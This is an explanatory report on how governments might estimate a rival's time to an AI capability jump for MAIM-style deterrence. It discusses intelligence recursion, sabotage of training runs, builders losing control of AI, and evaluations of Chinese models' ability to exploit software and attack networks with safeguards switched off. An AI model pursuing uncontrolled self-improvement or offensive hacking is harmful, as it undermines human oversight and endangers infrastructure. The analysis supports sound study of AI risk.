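# How Close Is a Rival to an AI Capability Jump? Why Outsiders Cannot Easily Tell, and What That Does to Deterrence

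## What an outsider has to estimate, and why deterrence depends on it

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and each government has reason to follow the other side's progress closely, partly because the other side might achieve a capability jump. A capability jump is a rise in what one country's AI project can do that is fast and large enough to change the balance of power between states. A state that fears a jump by its rival may try to deter it, and then has to estimate from outside how many months the rival still needs, using released models, chip shipments, published research and intelligence from spies.

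### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers first gather and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers call the amount of calculation "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

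Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then train further. They may feed it examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning in those fields needs few people. Developers can also wrap the model in software, known as scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps. A model equipped this way is called an agent. Finally, developers can give the model more time to work through intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute per question but can let it solve harder problems.

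The later stages of a model's development are harder for an outside analyst to observe. Pre-training needs buildings full of chips, which satellites can find, but better reinforcement learning or scaffolding is a change of software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models run longer, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and training runs. A model can therefore become much more capable after the most visible work on it has ended.

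A rival can also acquire a leading system without building one. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another shortcut, but it works only after somebody has built the stronger model.

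### What a jump would mean for a rival

Much of the case for alarm comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes two levels of advantage. At the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", a state might hold a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the higher level, "strategic monopoly", it could not. If a state's AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped a retaliatory strike, the fate of other states would depend on that state's will.

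Any one of these weapons may prove impossible to build, so the argument depends more on the rate of invention. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with vastly superior AI could develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else, whatever those breakthroughs turned out to be. They find the most plausible route to such superiority to be an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, nominally matching the labour of a million researchers. Their conclusion requires far less, since even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A lead of a few months might then become too large to close. The builders might also lose control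 of their AI systems, which would endanger the rival too.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of this literature, Oscar Delaney notes that even a superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Commanders can cut their launch systems off from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable them. Delaney still estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had such a system. That expectation matters more for deterrence than whether it is accurate, because governments act on what they expect.

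### Deterrence and the MAIM proposal

A state deters an act by threatening a response that makes the act less attractive. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, David Abecassis sets out what deterrence requires. The deterring state draws a red line, an act or level of capability that it says or implies it will answer with force or sabotage. The other side must believe that the state is able and willing to carry out the threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the other side would gain from the act. The state must also be able to see when someone crosses the line. Over Taiwan, the threat is American military intervention and severe economic harm, and the implied red line is a large-scale Chinese attack, which observers could recognise without a forecast once it started.

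Deterrence can take two forms. In deterrence by denial, a state threatens to make the act fail. The classic case is arming an ally, since an invader who expects to lose may not attack. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted by the Atlantic Council, says denial "requires convincing an opponent that he will not attain his goals on the ...". In deterrence by punishment, the act may well succeed, but the state threatens to hurt the offender so badly elsewhere that success is no longer worth having. Economic sanctions work this way, as does the threat to destroy an enemy's cities. A state can punish an act after it is complete but can deny it only before then, so denial requires intelligence about how far along the act is.

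Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, applies this logic to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, and that a state that knows this should hesitate to make one. The means escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes on the same targets and, finally, attacks on things unrelated to AI. Most of these are forms of denial, though the last verges on punishment. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power would retaliate after an attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works by pre-emption, with a state disrupting a project when it perceives an imminent threat. The state therefore has to see enough of its rival's progress, early enough to act, to distinguish a dangerous project from a data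 centre that serves ordinary customers. This is why the proposal calls for inspections as well as spying. Critics dispute whether its red lines are clear enough to enforce.

### The time-left formula

Whether a threat is imminent is a question about time. In its simplest form, the estimate that a deterring state needs is:

time left = (threshold − present position) ÷ speed

The threshold is the level of capability at which a jump begins or becomes dangerous. The present position is the capability level of the rival's best model, released or not. Speed is how fast the rival is closing the gap between the two.

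Capability has no natural unit. Test scores stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and compute measures what goes into a model rather than what it can do. A workable substitute is the month of progress at the 2024–25 pace, or the distance the frontier covered in an average calendar month of those two years. This uses time to measure distance, as hikers do when they say a village is four hours away. A speed of 1 then means the rival is advancing as fast as the frontier did in 2024–25, and a speed of 2 means twice as fast.

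A rival that is 24 of these months short of the threshold and moving at double speed needs 24 ÷ 2 = 12 calendar months to reach it. Using this unit also helps avoid a mistake in comparing two countries. If a rival's models match the leader's six calendar months late while the frontier is moving at double speed, the rival trails by 12 months of progress, not six.

Modest errors in the inputs can produce large errors in the estimate. If the distance could be anywhere from 18 to 30 and the speed anywhere from 1.5 to 3, the estimate of 12 months becomes a range from 6 months (18 ÷ 3) to 20 months (30 ÷ 1.5). The problem gets worse as the rival gets closer, because an error of six units either way is a quarter of a distance of 24 but three quarters of a distance of 8. At a speed of 2, a rival 8 units away would be four months from the jump, but with that error the true figure could be anywhere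 from one to seven months.

The formula also treats speed as constant, but a rival may accelerate as its AI takes over more of the research. If the rival in the example doubles its speed again after six months, it arrives in nine months instead of 12. If it worked at ten times the 2024–25 pace from the start, it would arrive in about ten weeks. The threshold may change too. Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries' capabilities, and that no discrete level of AI brings it by itself. On that view, the threshold rises as the deterring state's own AI improves.

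Intelligence services have made similar estimates for nuclear weapons. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, gave an example to a commission on the intelligence agencies in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). Iran might take about ten years to make a nuclear weapon using its own capabilities. But after the break-up of the Soviet Union, nuclear material and experts could suddenly reach Iran from abroad, and a straight-line projection could then take "a sharp knee in the curve". Stolen model weights would change an AI estimate in the same way, because the rival's capability would jump while its chips, staff and own rate of research stayed the same.

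### Secrets and mysteries

At the same hearing, Nye distinguished secrets from mysteries. A spy can steal a secret, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. Theft does not help with a mystery, because even the people who hold the files do not know the answer. Yeltsin himself, for example, could not have known whether he would still be in power in Russia a year later. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, makes nearly the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, but uses "puzzle" instead of "secret". The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other collection to solve such puzzles. The answer to a mystery depends on many factors and how they will interact in the future. An analyst cannot look it up, but can frame the mystery by identifying the critical factors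 and asking how they have behaved in the past.

The rival's present position is mostly a secret. Its engineers know how many chips they have and how their unreleased models perform, and a well-placed source could pass that on. The threshold is closer to a mystery, since nobody has yet watched a capability jump and learned at what level it begins. The rival's speed is partly a secret and partly a mystery. The rival knows how fast it has been improving, but even its own builders are uncertain about next year's rate. Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at identifying software vulnerabilities, a narrow question about their own product.

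Every later step of the estimate, from the rival's chip count to the length of a takeoff (the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them), involves a secret, a mystery or both. A secret calls for more collection. For mysteries, Nye recommended diverse open sources and several agencies working in parallel, because diplomats' analysts tend to be more hopeful and the military's more pessimistic. Confusing the two can lead to wrong estimates. Treverton recalls that US intelligence treated Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as a puzzle, and got it wrong. Analysts who treated them as a mystery might have turned from technical details to Saddam Hussein's thinking, and asked whether fear of local enemies could lead him to boast of weapons he lacked. A government that is behind in AI could have a similar motive to exaggerate, and one that fears sabotage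 has a motive to look slower than it is.

### False alarms and missed warnings

An outsider can raise a false alarm by judging that the rival is close to the threshold when it is not, or miss a warning by failing to see that it is. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. They might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model architecture, and Washington would do nothing until China had superintelligence.

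With the same evidence, a state can usually make one of these errors less likely only by making the other more likely. Take the range of 6 to 20 months from the worked example. A state that plans to act just before month 12 will be about six months late if the low figure was right. If it instead strikes in month six and the high figure was right, it will have attacked a project that was still 14 months short of the threshold. Better spying can reduce the uncertainty that comes from secrets, but the uncertainty that comes from mysteries remains, and the state has to decide which error it would rather risk.

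## Deciding what counts as the jump

An analyst can set the threshold for a jump in several places. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the start of an intelligence recursion. AI companies have written other thresholds into their safety policies, and a general staff may care most about a single skill, such as breaking into power grids. The choice of threshold determines what the analyst has to measure and how much of it outsiders could see.

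### Candidate thresholds

To test for an intelligence recursion, or AI research without human researchers, an analyst would list the steps in building a model, from choosing a question to judging the result, and check which ones still need people. A project can automate most of its research work long before it qualifies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes an example from April 2026 in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment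 themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents did nearly all of this research, measured in hours, but it was not a recursion because it could not have started without people.

The work left to people is mostly judging which direction to take, and that is hard to score. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time. An outsider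 could not run this test on a rival without the rival's research logs.

Anthropic's threshold, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy for handling dangerous capabilities, concerns the speed of progress, so a project can reach it while people are still involved in the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the policy as setting two conditions. The company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anyone applying this test needs the present rate, the earlier rate and an explanation of the difference. A speed of 2 in the time-left formula is nearly the same threshold, but the formula compares a project with the whole frontier in 2024–25, while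 Anthropic compares itself with its own past.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either an AI agent that outdoes human research scientists or an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Judging whether a model has reached "High" requires measuring how much more researchers get done with it. Judging the fivefold speed-up requires agreeing on what a generation is, and because the speed-up must last several months, it can only be confirmed late. A project that had sustained it for three months would already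 have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

Dangerous skills are easier to test. For a cyber threshold, testers can give a model real software or a mock company network and see whether it finds the flaws and breaks in without help. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of defensive use. For a biological threshold, testers can compare how far novices get in laboratory work with and without the model. If the rival releases the model, outsiders can run these tests too. But a skill threshold is a poor guide to whether a project is pulling away from its competitors, since a defender with a similar model can find and patch the same flaws. A state that fears "subnuclear dominance" would need to know whether the rival's model could disable the state's infrastructure, which depends as much on the state's defences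 as on the model. Biological thresholds mostly concern individuals and small groups, so they are even less relevant to the balance between two nuclear powers.

A speed threshold is closer to what worries the advocates of MAIM, the rate of invention. It also has the fullest public record of an attempt to apply it, which Anthropic and an outside evaluator produced between February and November 2026.

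### Surveys and lines of code

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that many of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the models, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found this evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Better survey data would not have answered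 this objection, which was about where to put the threshold.

Anthropic later reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

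Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that the code figure still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. If they spent half their time coding before AI, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, a standard economic model (the Cobb–Douglas function) gives a gain of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. The gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable now as it was before 2025. One reply to Kwa disputes this assumption because easier coding may let a team try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower guess, that AI had sped up Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times.

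Even an agreed figure for staff productivity would not settle how fast the models are improving. Progress comes from both better methods and more compute, so Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that two-to-threefold increase, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Without that last adjustment, the same reasoning implies that a labour speedup of 2.8, Kwa's figure, would make methods improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. A developer could therefore produce eight times as much code and still be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

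### METR's assessment

METR tried to measure the models' progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the models themselves. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

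The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. METR could date an unreleased model by the day most employees gained access.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
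|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The confidence interval is too narrow for this purpose because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure is lower when other developers are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The figure also depends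 on the baseline. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 and its normal rate was 20 per cent higher, a speed of 1.9 becomes about 1.6.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If that share applies to the main estimate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the additional 0.9 in speed, and Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, they put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

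Most of the evidence behind these judgements is secret. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of what the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

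Outsiders have therefore had to argue over what they can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against this. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If that is right, part of the year's gain came from one large model, and that part is weak evidence about the next year's pace.

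A harder challenge is identifying what caused a speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through problems in steps. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. If so, Anthropic could meet the first condition of its threshold by moving twice as fast, but fail the second because automated research would not be the cause. METR's view that AI is now the main cause counts against this, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that view, so a reader without access to them cannot settle the point.

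The index's benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and AI may be improving at open-ended research at a different rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations of the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, they would not affect an estimate of speed, because the extrapolations and the internal figures would grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks overstate the speed as well as the level. The data come from other companies, so they cast doubt on the method but cannot correct the number for Anthropic.

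### Whether Anthropic had crossed its line

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described Anthropic as less confident in that rating than before, partly because the models had become too capable for the best tests to measure.

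The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

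Anthropic's position then changed within days. In the first week of November, it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met it. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

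Anthropic and METR had read the same private report, and little of their disagreement over July was about facts. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate, so each side's verdict depended on how it chose to describe a number close to the threshold. The November announcement did not resolve this. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that METR had been right about July. Since such a declaration is partly a forecast, a foreign government that had drawn its red line at an observed doubling could read it and still not know whether Anthropic had crossed that line.

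A spy inside Anthropic could have learned in August that the company was less sure than its public report suggested, which was a valuable secret. Stealing the redacted evidence would also give another state a better estimate than the public one. But METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about it. METR's own team was not unanimous. Whether Anthropic had crossed its line was therefore partly a mystery even to the people with the best access to its files.

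### Why a gradual speed-up has no moment of crossing

Anyone who measures speed has to average over a period, and different histories can produce the same average. Suppose a project ran at a constant 1.9 times its old rate for a year, never reaching 2. If it had instead accelerated evenly from 1 to 2.8 times its old rate, its average and total progress would be the same, but it would have passed 2 in the seventh month and ended the year moving almost 50% faster than its average. An analyst could tell the two histories apart from the scores of models built along the way, but those models arrive only every few months and their scores are noisy.

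In the accelerating case, speed rises by 0.15 a month. If an analyst can measure it to within 0.5 at any moment, they cannot rule out a crossing once the true speed reaches 1.5, a little over three months in, and cannot confirm one until it reaches 2.5, at the end of the tenth month. For more than six months, then, the analyst cannot tell whether the crossing has happened. That is over half of the 12 months the rival had left in the earlier worked example. METR's main confidence interval for Anthropic is wider than the one assumed here.

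A recursion has no clear beginning, because people's share of the research shrinks gradually. Anthropic describes staff who have stopped writing code and now direct and review Claude's, and says that human review has become a new bottleneck as the volume grows. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told it of "signs of life". If those signs grow, a laboratory may keep people involved for months after their work has stopped affecting the pace. How quickly the faster research would lead to a takeoff is a separate question. An outside analyst can at best give a window of months in which the recursion probably began, and should expect even the rival's own managers to disagree about the date.

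## Placing a rival's released models on a scale

The time-left formula also requires the rival's present position, which outsiders can partly assess by testing its released models. If a model is open-weight, a foreign government can run it on its own machines and study it for weeks without the developer's knowledge. To turn test results into a claim such as "China is eight months behind," an analyst has to condense thousands of right and wrong answers into a score for each model, then convert the difference between two scores into months.

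### From answers to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department, uses an approach based on item response theory. Psychologists developed the theory for exams, where a pupil's mark depends on how hard the paper was as well as on the pupil. It separates the two by estimating the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

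chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Nobody can observe capability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so a computer program estimates them by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that most models fail gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high capability.

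Under this formula, the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI expresses capability in points, much like chess ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated until then. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10 to the power of 460/400, or about 14. By this formula, GPT-5.5 has a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time, and a 61 per cent chance of solving one that V4 solves one time in ten. Over a whole benchmark the difference looks smaller,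 because both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest.

To measure the gap in months, CAISI plotted models' scores against their release dates and fitted straight trend lines through the frontier models. The gap is how far back one has to go to find American models at the Chinese model's level. V4 was about eight months behind, since it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. If the American frontier gained 460 points in that time, it rose by nearly 58 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4's score, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks. The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by much more.

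The result also depends on how fast the leader was moving. If American models had been gaining 115 points a month, the same 460 points would have meant a lag of four months. The time-left formula counts months of progress at the 2024–25 pace. In that unit, V4's lag is roughly ten months if the frontier has moved 1.4 times as fast since October 2025. The 1.4 was METR's figure with other developers' models included.

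### Why DeepSeek's own tests implied two months

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results could support either figure, depending on which ones an analyst uses.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
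| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but was 14 to 17 percentage points behind on the last three benchmarks. One possible reason is that developers can prepare for public tests or accidentally train on their questions. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which scores to report. Secrecy cannot fully explain the gap, however, because CAISI took the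 hacking challenges from a university's training platform and does not count them as held-out. V4 may be weaker at long tasks in which one mistake spoils the rest.

The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, and software engineering has two, so the three tests on which V4 did worst carry half the total weight, while three mathematics tests together carry a fifth. A security agency has good reason to care more about hacking than about school competitions, but a different agency could defend different weights and get a smaller gap from the same answers.

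CAISI also belongs to one of the competing governments. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Still, the same pattern appears in several Chinese models. In that first evaluation, the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The model scored 89.3 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against GPT-5's 89.8, and beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5. A single unlucky test run would not explain this pattern, though tests that happen to suit American models might.

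A blogger who writes as datamager built a scale with the same statistical theory but a different collection of benchmarks. On that scale, the best open-weight model reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. The first Chinese model CAISI tested that was that good was V4, in April. The two scales therefore differ by three months, even though they are of the same type and use the same American model as the reference point.

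Item response theory has its own weaknesses. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. CAISI's chart is based on 35 models, while an exam board may have thousands of pupils. CAISI's version of the formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. If a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, that number is an average that may misstate both abilities.

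### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, on 16 July 2026. China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) reported its strong public results within days. On datamager's scale, K3 reached 1,846 points against 1,900 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This 54-point gap was the smallest between open-weight models and the frontier since the chart began in 2023. The frontier had risen by about 45 points a month, so the gap would be a lag of about five weeks.

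Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts said K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study covering two tests of how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One of them, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, requires a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model earns credit for each stage, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models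 averaged 76.2, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the flaws, whereas the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable models.

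UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their usual tests, and K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. That is far below the American models' average of nearly half, but K3 could have been either one modest improvement or several away from its first full exploit.

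The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which would have made them refuse some tasks. The publicly available versions were therefore less useful for hacking than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Removing the safeguards is reasonable when assessing a contest between states, because a government working with the developer could do the same. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route through it.

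The results show a large gap in one dangerous skill that public rankings barely revealed. They do not show that K3 was harmless or that Chinese progress had stalled. In June, the most cyber-capable open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack. K3 clearly did better on both. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. A state worried about its own hospitals and power stations would need to know about that ability no matter how far ahead the American models were.

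### Why the estimates disagree

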